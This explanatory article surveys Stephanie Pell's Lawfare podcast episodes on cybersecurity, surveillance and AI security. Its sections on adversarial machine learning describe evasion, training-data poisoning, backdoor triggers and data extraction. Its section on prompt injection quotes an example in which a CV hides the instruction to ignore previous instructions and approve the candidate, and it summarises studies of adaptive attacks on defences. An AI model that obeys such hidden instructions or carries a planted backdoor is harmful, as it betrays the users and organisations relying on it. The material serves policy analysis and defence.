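# Stephanie Pell's Lawfare podcast interviews on AI, cybersecurity and surveillance

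## Who is Stephanie Pell, and which of her episodes bear on AI and security?

Stephanie Pell is an American lawyer, a former federal prosecutor and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. As a senior editor of the online publication Lawfare, she interviewed lawyers and researchers for its daily podcast, mostly about cybersecurity, privacy and government surveillance. Between March 2023 and August 2024 she took part in at least fourteen episodes on computer security or access to personal data. Only one is directly about artificial intelligence. The others cover insecure software, hacking, surveillance and the trade in personal data, which are relevant to AI because AI products are software and many use personal data.

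Lawfare covers national security law. The Washington Times lists its founders as Benjamin Wittes, a former editorial writer; Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush; and Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with Brookings, and Pell worked for both at the same time. Lawfare says its team members use the podcast to interview policymakers, scholars, journalists, analysts "and each other", so Pell has also been a guest. The show was called The Lawfare Podcast until spring 2024, when it became Lawfare Daily. Lawfare now has a separate show on AI, Scaling Laws, listed on its *Podcasts* page.

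### Career

Pell has a bachelor's degree in English literature and speech communication, a master's in speech communication, and a law degree, all from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. She was a federal prosecutor for more than fourteen years, according to Brookings. She worked as an assistant US attorney in southern Florida and as a trial attorney in the Justice Department's counterterrorism section, then as counsel to the head of the department's National Security Division and to the deputy attorney general.

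Pell was a lead prosecutor of Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom the government held as an enemy combatant before charging him in an ordinary criminal court, where a jury convicted him of terrorism offences. She also helped lead the prosecution of Conor Claxton and other members of the Irish Republican Army, who had bought weapons in South Florida and smuggled them into Belfast during the Northern Ireland peace negotiations.

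After working for a department that conducts surveillance, Pell joined the House Judiciary Committee, which writes the limits on it, as a lawyer for the majority in the Congress of 2009 to 2011. She was lead counsel on two surveillance statutes. The committee was considering how to reform the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which governs how investigators can get emails and phone records from the companies that hold them. Parts of the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 law that widened the government's investigative powers, were up for renewal.

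Pell then joined West Point, the US Army's academy, where she was a tenured associate professor and cyber ethics fellow at the Army Cyber Institute, with a joint appointment in English and philosophy. She designed and taught the academy's first course on cyber ethics. The research interests in her Brookings biography include surveillance, reproductive privacy, cyberwarfare and the effect of technology on racial equity, but AI is not named among them.

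Her Lawfare post is harder to date. She held it by 24 January 2022, when *Stephanie Pell Q&A* (Swain, 2022) announced a live interview about how she came to work at Lawfare. She still held it on 21 August 2024, the date of the latest episode in the table below. By July 2026 Brookings listed the editorship among her past positions, without an end date, though Lawfare's undated biography, *Stephanie Pell*, still calls her a senior editor. She therefore left between August 2024 and July 2026.

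### The episodes

| Date | Subject | Others taking part | Pell's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy | Eugenia Lostri; Saraphin Dhanani as host | Guest |
| 3 May 2023 | Attacks on AI systems (adversarial machine learning) | Jim Dempsey, Jonathan Spring | Host |
| 9 June 2023 | Regulating companies that sell personal data (data brokers) | Justin Sherman | Host |
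| 16 November 2023 | The sale of data on US military personnel | Justin Sherman, Hayley Barton, Brady Allen Kruse | Host |
| 4 December 2023 | Government purchases of private data | Matthew Tokson | Host |
| 23 January 2024 | The securities regulator's case against the software company SolarWinds | Shoba Pillay, Jennifer Lee | Host |
| 24 January 2024 | Legal liability for insecure software | Jim Dempsey | Host |
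| 28 February 2024 | A senator's investigation of the data broker Near Intelligence | Justin Sherman | Host |
| 8 April 2024 | US cybersecurity law and policy | Jim Dempsey, John Carlin | Host |
| 16 April 2024 | The House vote on Section 702, a foreign surveillance law | Molly Reynolds, Preston Marquis; Benjamin Wittes as host | Guest |
| 29 April 2024 | A new law on data brokers | Justin Sherman | Host |
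| 14 May 2024 | Police hacking against international cyber crime | Gavin Wilde, Emma Landi | Host |
| 19 August 2024 | Building security into software from the start | Eugenia Lostri, Justin Sherman | Host |
| 21 August 2024 | The dismissal of most charges against SolarWinds | Shoba Pillay, Jennifer Lee | Host |

Pell may well have recorded other episodes, particularly in 2022. The one AI episode, *Jim Dempsey and Jonathan Spring on Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, featured two co-authors of a report from Stanford and Georgetown universities. Dempsey was a policy adviser at Stanford, and Spring worked for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps companies and public services defend their systems.

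A few guests appear repeatedly. Sherman, who runs the consultancy Global Cyber Strategies and was a senior fellow at Duke University, appears five times. *Justin Sherman on Regulating the Data Broker Industry* (Pell and Sherman, 2023) covers two bills from an earlier Congress. In November 2023, he and two co-authors discussed the findings of their Duke study in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Pell, Sherman and colleagues, 2023). *Justin Sherman on Senator Wyden's Investigation of Near Intelligence Inc* (Pell, Sherman and Patja, 2024), from the following February, is about a broker that allegedly helped an anti-abortion group aim advertisements at visitors to 600 Planned Parenthood clinics. Sherman returned that April, after Congress had passed a law. Dempsey appears three times, on AI, general cybersecurity law and software liability. Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity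 & Tech* lists the software liability episode beside a paper he wrote on the same subject.

Sherman or Dempsey appeared in eight of the twelve episodes that Pell hosted. The episodes on data brokers featured critics of the industry and nobody from it. The two SolarWinds episodes lean towards the perspective of defence lawyers. Their guests, Pillay and Lee, were partners at the law firm Jenner & Block, although Pillay had been a federal prosecutor and Lee an enforcement official at the securities regulator. *Shoba Pillay and Jennifer Lee on the SEC SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (Pell, Pillay and colleagues, 2024) covers the case when it was new, and Pell, Pillay and Lee discussed it again seven months later.

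### What a host's question reveals

Pell's questions show what she thought worth asking, but they are weak evidence of what she believes. An exchange about a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, illustrates this. Under the rule, which took effect in December 2023, a company with publicly traded shares must decide whether a cyber incident is "material", meaning important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. If it is, the company must tell shareholders within four days of deciding so. Pell, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) discussed the rule in the episode of 8 April 2024, *Jim Dempsey and John Carlin on U.S. Cybersecurity Law and Policy*, and Pell asked whether it "was fair, and has the elements necessary to achieve its purpose".

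Carlin, a lawyer in private practice who had held senior posts at the Justice Department, did not find the rule unfair on its face. The disclosure deadline starts running only when the company has judged the incident material, and he read the rule as sparing companies from publishing technical detail that would help the next attacker. He had reservations about enforcement. A missed revenue forecast can be measured, but the SEC also expects companies to weigh the damage to their reputation, which is much harder to judge. He thought fairness would therefore depend on how far the SEC deferred to them.

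Dempsey said he agreed with all of this, then answered the other half of the question. He said the rule would "probably have zero impact" on companies' actual security practices, except perhaps by getting the attention of the last boards of directors that had ignored the subject. Carlin replied that the SEC would say its job is to see that investors get reliable information, not to secure companies. The two men differed less about the rule than about what purpose to judge it by, a point Pell's wording had left open. She did not choose between them and moved directly to an executive order on the sale of Americans' data to hostile countries.

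Pell was not always so neutral. Later in the same conversation, Dempsey described how a court had blocked a federal attempt to make states check the cybersecurity of drinking water systems. Pell called the situation "really problematic" but offered no remedy before moving on to hospitals. In *Shoba Pillay and Jennifer Lee on the Dismissal of Charges* (Pell, Pillay and colleagues, 2024), she asked Lee about the "efficacy or ethics" of bringing a case partly to test the limits of the law. Pell is a former prosecutor who had taught ethics to cadets, so her mention of ethics suggests a concern, but she does not answer the question herself in the transcript.

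Guests, too, speak in more than one capacity. Sherman and Lostri had interviewed staff at Google, Microsoft and other organisations for a paper on secure software. In *Eugenia Lostri and Justin Sherman on Security by Design in Practice* (Pell, Lostri and colleagues, 2024), Sherman distinguished what those people had told them from what he personally thought. Most guests were less careful about this distinction. An author discussing a report may offer opinions that go further than the report does, so the two need separate labels.

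Lawfare publishes transcripts for only some episodes, including those of 8 April, 29 April, 19 August and 21 August 2024, which limits how much of this can be checked in writing. Software produced at least three of these four transcripts and made mistakes, so their exact wording should be treated with some caution. In one of the April transcripts, for example, the 8-K, the form companies use to report major events to investors, appears as "AK". Published summaries are weaker evidence, because they give the topics but usually not who said what. The description of the AI episode on the podcast page includes a warning that the weakness of AI systems "may not be getting adequate attention", which could be Pell's judgement, the guests' or an editor's.

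Pell's two guest appearances reveal more of her opinions than the questions she asks as an interviewer. In Lawfare's *Biden's Cybersecurity Strategy*, she discussed an article she had written with Lostri. According to a rerun notice on the page for Lawfare's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Algorithms*, she was also among the colleagues Wittes questioned immediately after the Section 702 vote. Her signed writing is a more reliable source still, because it states her views directly. Duke Today's *Yes, You're Being Watched on the Internet* (2025) quotes a 2024 paper in which Pell and Jolynn Dellinger examined the surveillance of women after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion: "In some respects, history is repeating itself."

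### Terms

The Fourth Amendment is the constitutional starting point for most of the surveillance episodes. It bars unreasonable searches and often requires investigators to get a warrant, a judge's permission based on evidence, before they search. Data brokers matter because the Amendment restricts the government but not private companies. These brokers collect and sell personal information, usually about people they don't deal with directly, and government agencies can buy it. Government lawyers have mostly concluded that these purchases don't require a warrant, according to Lawfare's summary of the conversation with Tokson. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, regards the practice as an evasion of the Constitution.

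Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each. This collection also picks up Americans' calls and messages with those foreigners, and the long dispute over the law is about what officials may do with the Americans' communications.

Law enforcement hacking is when police or prosecutors break into computers to investigate or disrupt crime. Officers might enter a criminal group's server to copy its records or take the keys that unlock its victims' files. In *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, Wilde and Landi (2024) broadly welcomed the growth of such operations in Western countries but warned of new policy problems at home and abroad. Pell interviewed them three weeks after the paper came out, in the episode *Law Enforcement Hacking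 as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Pell, Wilde and Landi, 2024).

Hackers exploit vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a system, such as a factory-set password that nobody changes. Software liability is a software maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by its insecure software, and a safe harbor is a rule that shields a company from liability if it has followed specified practices. Reform proposals usually pair the two, so that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to fix their products and the safe harbor defines how much care is enough. The required practices could include security by design, CISA's name for building products from the start to offer reasonable protection against intruders.

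Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make a machine-learning system fail or leak information, and of defences against them. Most current AI is built with machine learning, in which developers give a program many examples and the program adjusts itself until it can handle new cases, without anyone writing out the rules. An attacker can therefore target the examples or give the finished system an input chosen to mislead it, and may not need to find a flaw in the code.

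## How can AI systems be attacked, and does ordinary cybersecurity cover it?

An attacker can mislead an AI system, corrupt its training examples, or question it until its answers reveal private data. Ordinary cybersecurity covers part of the problem. Engineers can limit the damage with methods they already use for other software, but they often cannot fix the underlying weakness as they would a bug. Pell's episode of 3 May 2023 was about a report with much the same argument, published before AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, came into wide use.

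### The episode and the report

Pell's 57-minute conversation with Jim Dempsey and Jonathan Spring appears to have no published transcript, but Lawfare's summary lists three subjects: how AI systems can be attacked, how their weaknesses compare with those of traditional software, and how far the problem is social as well as technological. The arguments are in the report and in an article Dempsey published three weeks before the episode.

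*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford policy programme. Both of Pell's guests helped to organise the workshop, whose participants came from industry, universities, law and government. Most participants supported the recommendations, but the report's 17 authors did not necessarily endorse each one, and it does not represent the official view of CISA, where Spring worked. The workshop took place four months before ChatGPT's release, and the report mentions ChatGPT only in an endnote about users who got it to ignore its safety rules.

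### The main kinds of attack

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes a reference guide to these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on a system in training from attacks on a finished one.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished system so that the system gets it wrong, sometimes with a change too small for a person to notice. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker adds or changes some of the examples. In one version, called a backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in those examples and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger an error.

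Other attackers want information. By querying a working system and studying its answers, they may be able to reconstruct some of its training data or work out whether a particular record was in it. This matters most in fields such as medicine, where the records are sensitive. Attackers may also extract details of the model itself, the mathematical core that training produces. Many of these attacks require no inside knowledge and can be carried out with an ordinary customer's access.

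A self-driving car's camera sends images to a model that has learned from many others what road signs look like. In a simple example of evasion, researchers showed in 2018 that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make such a model classify it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. They did not need to break into the car's computer. The weakness lay in the visual patterns the model had learned to associate with each sign, so there was not necessarily a faulty line of code for a programmer to find.

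Little evidence of real attacks existed when Musser and colleagues wrote their paper. The research organisation MITRE had collected 15 case studies, but only one, the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, involved outsiders using a standard technique from the research literature against a system in public use. Musser and colleagues suspected that such lists missed many attacks, because companies avoid publicity.

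Dempsey (2023) recalled in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* that he asked the workshop whether the danger was only theoretical. Participants from industry and government all said it was real. Some added that digital systems had so many other weaknesses that attackers did not yet need to attack the AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar point in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, predicting that attackers would probably get into most machine-learning systems through insecure software.

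### How AI weaknesses differ from software flaws

Musser and colleagues defined a vulnerability broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The stop-sign weakness fits this definition, so a company can assess and rank it like any other risk. But it is harder to fix than faulty code, which a programmer can usually correct with an update. The maker of the sign reader may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive, make it worse at reading ordinary signs, and introduce new weaknesses.

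Testing is also harder because the weakness comes from the interaction between the training data and the training method. Developers may not be able to predict it before training the model, and they cannot try every possible input afterwards. Some companies update their models continually or run slightly different versions on different devices, so an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another.

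It can be unclear what counts as an attack. Someone who wears sunglasses may confuse a face-recognition system without meaning any harm. Workshop participants therefore expected companies to leave known weaknesses in place more often than they do with ordinary software, and to put more effort into limiting the harm. The carmaker, for example, might check the camera's reading against a map of stop signs.

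Despite these differences, the workshop participants saw no need for separate AI security processes. An earlier paper from Harvard's Belfer Center had argued the opposite, that governments and businesses could not solve the problem with their existing tools. Both sides accepted that many of the weaknesses are inherent in the technology, but they disagreed about whether security processes still work when nobody can remove the flaw. Musser and colleagues reasonably answered that administrators already leave some vulnerable software running because updates are difficult, and manage the risk in other ways. Some AI weaknesses also arise from the connection between a model and the software around it, where familiar measures such as filtering inputs can help.

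### Who should be told about a weakness?

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually report it to the maker and keep it secret until the maker has a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), then gives the flaw a number, and a separate scoring system rates how serious it is. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one catalogue entry for a flaw in a machine-learning model. It described a way to bypass an email company's spam filter.

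Workshop participants disagreed about what to do when a flaw can't be fixed. One thought this justified more secrecy, since publishing the flaw would help attackers. Another argued for less, because secrecy is useful mainly for giving the maker time to prepare a fix, and if there won't be one, users need to know about the danger so that they can protect themselves. The second argument is stronger when users can do something about the danger, such as switching off a feature.

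It may also be unclear whom to tell about a vulnerability. One company may own the original model, another the adapted version and a third the patent on the training method. The CVE system generally lets a product's owner decide what counts as a vulnerability in it, a rule that is hard to apply if nobody knows who the owner is.

### Why the problem is partly social

Much of the report is about incentives and habits. Academic and commercial researchers have reason to pursue small improvements in performance scores, and by some counts less than 1 per cent of academic AI research dealt with adversarial attacks. The default settings of popular programming libraries favoured speed over security. One workshop participant estimated that a developer could add a machine-learning model to a product with two lines of code, while adding defences could take hundreds.

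Companies also had reasons not to look for security problems. Many security teams lacked the expertise to recognise an attack on a model, and several participants thought that AI flaws drew more attention than ordinary ones, which discouraged disclosure. Companies that discovered an attack rarely told their peers or customers. Technical advances would not change this if companies had no reason to use them.

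CSET's *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* describes many of the challenges as "social, not technical". In the full report's introduction, the authors more cautiously call the problems perhaps "as much social as they are technological". That wording fits their evidence better, since they were also unsure how far any general technical defence was possible.

### What the law covered in 2023

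The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, relies heavily on unauthorised access to a computer, and someone who puts tape on a stop sign has not accessed one. Another part of the law covers damage to a computer, which it defines broadly, but Musser and colleagues thought the stop-sign attack might still be hard to prosecute under it. Prosecutors could more easily bring a charge such as endangerment if the attack hurt someone, and could often charge wire fraud if an attack on AI caused financial loss.

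The authors therefore advised Congress not to create an offence of "AI hacking", which they feared would be too broad. Critics had long said the same of the existing Act because of the risk to researchers who test systems in good faith. In May 2022, the Justice Department had told its prosecutors to decline cases against such researchers.

It was less clear whether companies could be held liable for deploying vulnerable AI systems. No general cybersecurity law covered most of them, and private lawsuits almost never produced a clear ruling on liability for poor security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had brought many cases against companies that failed to protect customers' data. The authors thought it could treat releasing a vulnerable AI system the same way, or accuse a company of deception for exaggerating how robust its model was. No case had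 yet gone that far. A federal appeals court had accepted the FTC's authority over cybersecurity in 2015, but the authors thought a 2022 Supreme Court ruling on the powers of federal agencies had cast doubt on that authority.

Dempsey said the group did not ask for a new statute because it was not clear what an AI security law would contain or how it would differ from general cybersecurity law. The group instead made eleven recommendations in four areas.

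| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Security practice | Manage security risks throughout an AI system's life; try existing cybersecurity processes on AI weaknesses; consult experts on bias and reliability |
| Company culture | Share information about attacks; consider security at every stage of development; be open about the use of AI in high-risk decisions |
| Law | Have regulators explain how AI security fits their existing rules; leave anti-hacking law unchanged |
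| Research | Bring AI and cybersecurity researchers together; give AI security more public funding, including for free defensive tools; provide government test beds or audits |

Participants widely agreed that people should generally know when a company or public body is using AI on them in areas such as housing, credit or health care, but many opposed publishing every vulnerability.

### Instructions hidden in text

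The report does not discuss prompt injection, which has since become one of the main security problems for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A recruiter asks a language model to score job applications, and one candidate hides an instruction in their CV to ignore previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model receives the request and the CV as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data, so it may follow the candidate's instruction.

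The attacker changes the system's input without breaking into the system, as with the tape on the stop sign. The consequences can be worse when the model is an agent that can send messages or change files. David C advised designers to assume that a successful attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow.

SQL injection, the older problem in the article's title, lets an attacker type a database command into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent it with a standard technique that keeps user input separate from commands. David C thought that prompt injection might never have an equivalent solution. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued that the database fix works every time if applied correctly, and that databases would not be safe to use if it worked only 99 per cent of the time. He therefore rejected the common reply that no security measure is perfect.

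Early tests made many defences look better than they were because the testers used a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used attacks that adapt to the defence. One defence it tested marked the trusted text for the model, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. The automated attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. In a separate test, people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

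*AutoDojo* (2026) compared ten defences and found a similar problem with filters. One filter, protecting the older model GPT-4o mini, stopped every attack on the fixed list but let through 28 per cent of the adaptive ones. Some defences still offered protection, especially those that worked at the level of the whole system.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in ordinary application code that examined each answer before the user received it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for using conventional software controls, though the task was fairly easy for them, because searching an answer for a known secret is simpler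 than deciding whether an agent's email or payment is legitimate.

Later work has not settled the matter. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method meant to make agents more resistant, calls protection against adaptive attacks "an open question". It tested an automated adaptive attack, but in most cases the attacking program never received any signal it could learn from, so the paper does not count the attack's failure as a success for the defence. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a group of AI agents shared notes as they searched for attacks. The results suggest that more capable models are better at working together in this way, so progress in AI may help attackers as well as defenders.

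Attacks are also moving beyond the laboratory. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing their own tools. This supports the workshop's prediction that attacks would increase, although it does not show how often the tools succeed.

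### Which recommendations were taken up?

Progress is clearest in technical guidance. In 2023, Musser and colleagues complained that government advice on AI security was vague and did not discuss suitable countermeasures. The 2025 NIST guide describes specific attacks, possible defences and the limits of those defences. In a presentation on the new edition, Vassilev listed prompt injection, agents and attacks through suppliers among the updates. People from NIST, the American and British government AI institutes, Cisco and Northeastern University wrote the guide, so it is also an example of the collaboration the workshop wanted.

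The NIST guide falls short of the recommendation to regulators, which called for minimum security standards and an explanation of how each agency's powers apply to AI. The guide is voluntary and creates no legal standard, and Vassilev and colleagues leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. The European standards body ETSI has come closer with baseline security requirements for AI, but it is not an American regulator.

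British advice follows the workshop's general approach of managing a weakness that nobody can remove. David C linked the advice to the ETSI standard and recommended limiting what a model can do when it reads material from outsiders. A model that processes a stranger's email, for example, should have no more access than the stranger would. Companies should also keep records that help them spot failed attacks, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high, they may need to do the job without a language model.

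It is harder to find out what happened to the proposals for government test beds and a trusted place to share information about attacks. The NIST guide gives companies and researchers a common vocabulary, which would help with both but can't replace either.

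## Who should answer for insecure software, and how should government fight hackers?

When attackers exploit insecure software, its users usually pay for the damage, because software makers disclaim liability in their contracts. In January 2024, Jim Dempsey explained to Pell how Congress could make the makers liable for some of that damage without making them liable for every bug. In two episodes that spring, Pell discussed how the government was already requiring companies to report attacks and breaking into the attackers' computers.

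### Why software makers rarely pay

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for software makers to be liable for insecure products. Lawyers had debated the idea for years. Scott (2008) asked in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* whether its time had "finally come". According to Dempsey, though, no earlier White House strategy had endorsed it. In *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, Pell and Dempsey (2024) started from the question the strategy left open, which Dempsey put as "liability for what?" Nobody can make perfectly secure software at a price customers would pay, so the law needs a standard of care that defines how secure software must be.

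Dempsey found no adequate standard for software liability in existing law. Under warranty law, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit to sell. But the merchant can cancel the promise with words such as "as is", and software companies routinely do. They also tend to license their products instead of selling them, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a good or a service. Even if Congress closed these gaps, judges would still have to decide what makes software fit to sell.

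Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Trey Herr and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, preferred to base liability on negligence, but they too thought Congress would have to act and someone would have to define reasonable care. Another obstacle, according to *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025), is that courts are reluctant to make a careless person compensate strangers for purely financial losses, the kind most software failures cause.

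Products liability makes manufacturers responsible for defective products. It covers cars and toasters, but Dempsey said it does not cover software. He credited Fordham University law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky with showing its main attraction, which is that a court examines the product and doesn't have to reconstruct the decisions behind it. He worried that it would be slow. Courts spent decades working out case by case what counted as a reasonably safe car before the federal government set safety standards, and juries do not explain their verdicts.

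Dempsey also didn't think that courts could simply borrow the secure development framework published by NIST, the federal standards agency. The framework tells developers to identify their risks and follow "appropriate" practices, but it lets them decide what the risks are and which practices are appropriate. A company could complete every step and still sell an insecure product. Choi explains in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that the government has also asked NIST to develop AI standards, and that its reliance on the agency has renewed hopes for a "quick-fix solution" to software liability.

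### Dempsey's three-part proposal

Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* proposed a federal law with a fixed minimum standard, a more flexible test for other defects, and a safe harbor. He expected businesses to enforce the law by suing their suppliers, since he doubted that any regulator had the expertise and resources to do so.

Suppose two companies sell devices that control water pumps. One ships every device with the same factory password. The other gives each device its own password, but its software has a subtle flaw that lets an outsider take over the pump by sending a rare sequence of network messages.

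The fixed password would fall below what Dempsey calls the floor, a list of perhaps a few dozen to a hundred product features that developers know are dangerous and know how to avoid. If an intruder used the password to damage a customer's waterworks, the maker would be liable almost automatically. Dempsey wanted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to draw up the list after public consultation. The agency could start from MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses, which then had 934 entries. Dempsey answers the complaint that software changes too fast for fixed rules by pointing out that many of the most dangerous weaknesses keep reappearing on MITRE's annual list.

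The flaw in the other device would not be on the list, so a court would apply the design defect test from products liability law. It would ask whether the maker had passed up a reasonable alternative that would have made the device safer without costing much more. Dempsey accepted that courts would have to decide these questions case by case. He had consulted programmers as well as lawyers, and the programmers kept telling him that no list could cover every serious mistake.

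The maker of that device could escape liability through the safe harbor if it had followed specified development practices, which might include fuzz testing (feeding a program random input to see whether it breaks) and keeping a record of all the outside components in the product. The company with the fixed password could not use this defence, even if it had tested the rest of its device carefully. Neither company would owe anything unless someone exploited the flaw and caused harm. Dempsey called this limit a concession to industry, meant to stop people from hunting for harmless bugs to sue over.

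Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, welcomed the proposal and summarised it as sorting flaws into those that a maker should have found, those it could not reasonably have found, and those in between. According to Resilient Cyber's *Software*, the security specialist Jeff Williams objected that this sorting was unworkable because every type of vulnerability has examples ranging from the obvious to the "insanely complex". Path traversal, one of Dempsey's candidates for the floor, lets an attacker reach private files by manipulating file names. A basic check would catch some cases, but others arise only from an unusual combination of components.

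Williams's point is a good reason to keep the floor's list of weaknesses short, and Dempsey told Pell that CISA should choose only weaknesses that are "really concrete". A shared factory password easily qualifies, but path traversal may belong partly under the defects test. When Pell suggested that Dempsey's theme was not letting the perfect be the enemy of the good, he agreed "a hundred percent".

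### Would it work for AI?

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that products liability suits AI for much the same reason it appealed to Dempsey: a court can look for defects in the product when the developer's practices are hard to see. Lawsuits would also reveal information about risks while regulators are still learning what rules to write. Sharkey would eventually combine lawsuits with safety review before release, as the United States does with medicines.

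Whether AI counts as a product is less clear. Courts have traditionally looked for a physical object. When people became severely ill after using a book to identify wild mushrooms, a federal appeals court rejected their products liability claim against the publisher because the book's ideas were not a product. Someone has since ended up in hospital because an AI system misidentified a mushroom. Sharkey thinks the answer should depend on whether a company distributes the technology widely enough to cause widespread harm. By that test, the public version of ChatGPT looks like a product, while a system adapted to imitate one law firm's work may be closer to a service.

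Judges had already disagreed about whether products liability applies to social media. A California state court refused to apply it to the platforms, partly because each user experiences them differently. A federal court in the same state treated some of the platforms' features, including endless feeds, as products.

An injured person can instead sue for negligence and argue that the AI developer behaved unreasonably. In practice this overlaps with product liability, because most courts now judge a product's design by weighing its benefits against its risks, a test that Sharkey describes as influenced by negligence. The main practical difference is that someone suing for negligence needs evidence of how the developer worked, which may be difficult to get from an AI company.

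Dempsey's floor would fit the ordinary software around an AI model better than the model itself. A fixed administrator password is the same flaw in an AI agent as in a pump. But no known coding practice reliably prevents attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads, so putting that weakness on the list would make almost every developer liable. The defects test is more promising for these attacks. If one led an agent to send money to a criminal, the customer could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have required a person to approve each payment.

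The safe harbor would need the most change, because Dempsey based it on what developers do while building a product. Sharkey argues that AI companies cannot test a model before release and then ignore dangers that emerge in use. Drug companies must keep watching for side effects and update their warnings. A safe harbor for AI would therefore have to require monitoring after release.

Sharkey would also hold some developers responsible for what others build with their models. The Supreme Court has allowed claims against a manufacturer of ship turbines that needed asbestos parts supplied by another company. By analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards or warnings after learning that users were adapting it to produce sexual images of children.

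### Could one mistake bankrupt a company?

The most serious objection is about the size of the damages. Every customer receives the same code, so one flaw can harm all of them at once. The losses can also spread to people who never bought the software, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024. Many software markets have only a few large suppliers, so bankrupting one could leave its customers less secure. Musser argues that courts are especially wary of expanding liability when all three conditions are present. For example, a tenant in New York sued the electricity company after falling on dark stairs during a blackout. The state's highest court dismissed his claim because the company had no contract with him for the building's shared areas and might otherwise have faced unlimited claims.

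A simple cap on liability does not solve the problem. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, proposed in 2020 to cap liability at 15 per cent of a company's annual revenue. If 425 large customers could each sue for up to that amount, the company could owe almost 64 years of revenue. If the cap covered all claims together, the first customers to win in court might take all the money.

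Schneier replies to sceptics that courts already divide responsibility in complicated cases, such as a crash involving several drivers and a badly designed road. This addresses doubts about who should pay, but not Musser's concern about how much. Dempsey's requirement of actual harm doesn't resolve that concern either, because a widely used program can cause enormous harm. Musser suggests letting the company move all the claims into a single lawsuit that no victim could opt out of, and paying everyone from a fund limited to a share of the company's annual profits. A rule like this would strengthen Dempsey's proposal.

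The same problem affects AI. Sharkey treats mass distribution as a reason to apply products liability, while Musser treats it as a reason to limit damages. A law could do both by making developers liable and capping what they pay.

### The law after the episode

Software liability was still unsettled, with competing proposals, when Musser wrote in September 2025. Earlier that year, the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* said that software had largely escaped the liability rules that constrain other industries, but that this had begun to change even before powerful AI arrived.

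Without a special statute, claims over AI depend mostly on ordinary tort law, which governs compensation for harm. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu found that courts almost never rule for a company just because it complied with a technical standard, and rarely rule against it just because it violated one. An AI developer that follows a NIST guide can therefore cite this as evidence of care but can't count on immunity. Dempsey's floor and safe harbor would depart from this tradition, so he needed Congress to create them.

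### Should companies report attacks to investors or to the police?

Reporting rules are a milder form of pressure. In the episode of 8 April 2024, John Carlin explained why the securities regulator, the SEC, had written a separate rule for cyber incidents even though companies already had to disclose important events. The SEC saw that executives ranked cyber attacks among their greatest worries but rarely reported any to shareholders. It wanted technical staff to tell senior managers about incidents early enough for the managers to judge whether investors needed to know.

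Carlin's main concern was that the duties conflict. The FBI and other security agencies want a victim to contact them privately and early, when it knows almost nothing, and they often want the attack kept secret to avoid helping the intruder. The SEC and many privacy laws require public disclosure. Some companies had responded to the four-day deadline by announcing incidents that they said they did not yet consider important enough to require disclosure. Carlin took this as a sign of confusion about how the SEC would enforce the rule.

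Dempsey suspects the rule would do almost nothing for security, because the SEC can require a listed company to tell investors about an attack but has no general power to make the company fix its systems. Directors already had a duty under corporate law to oversee security. If disclosure does little to improve security, it is harder to justify when it also gets in the way of an investigation.

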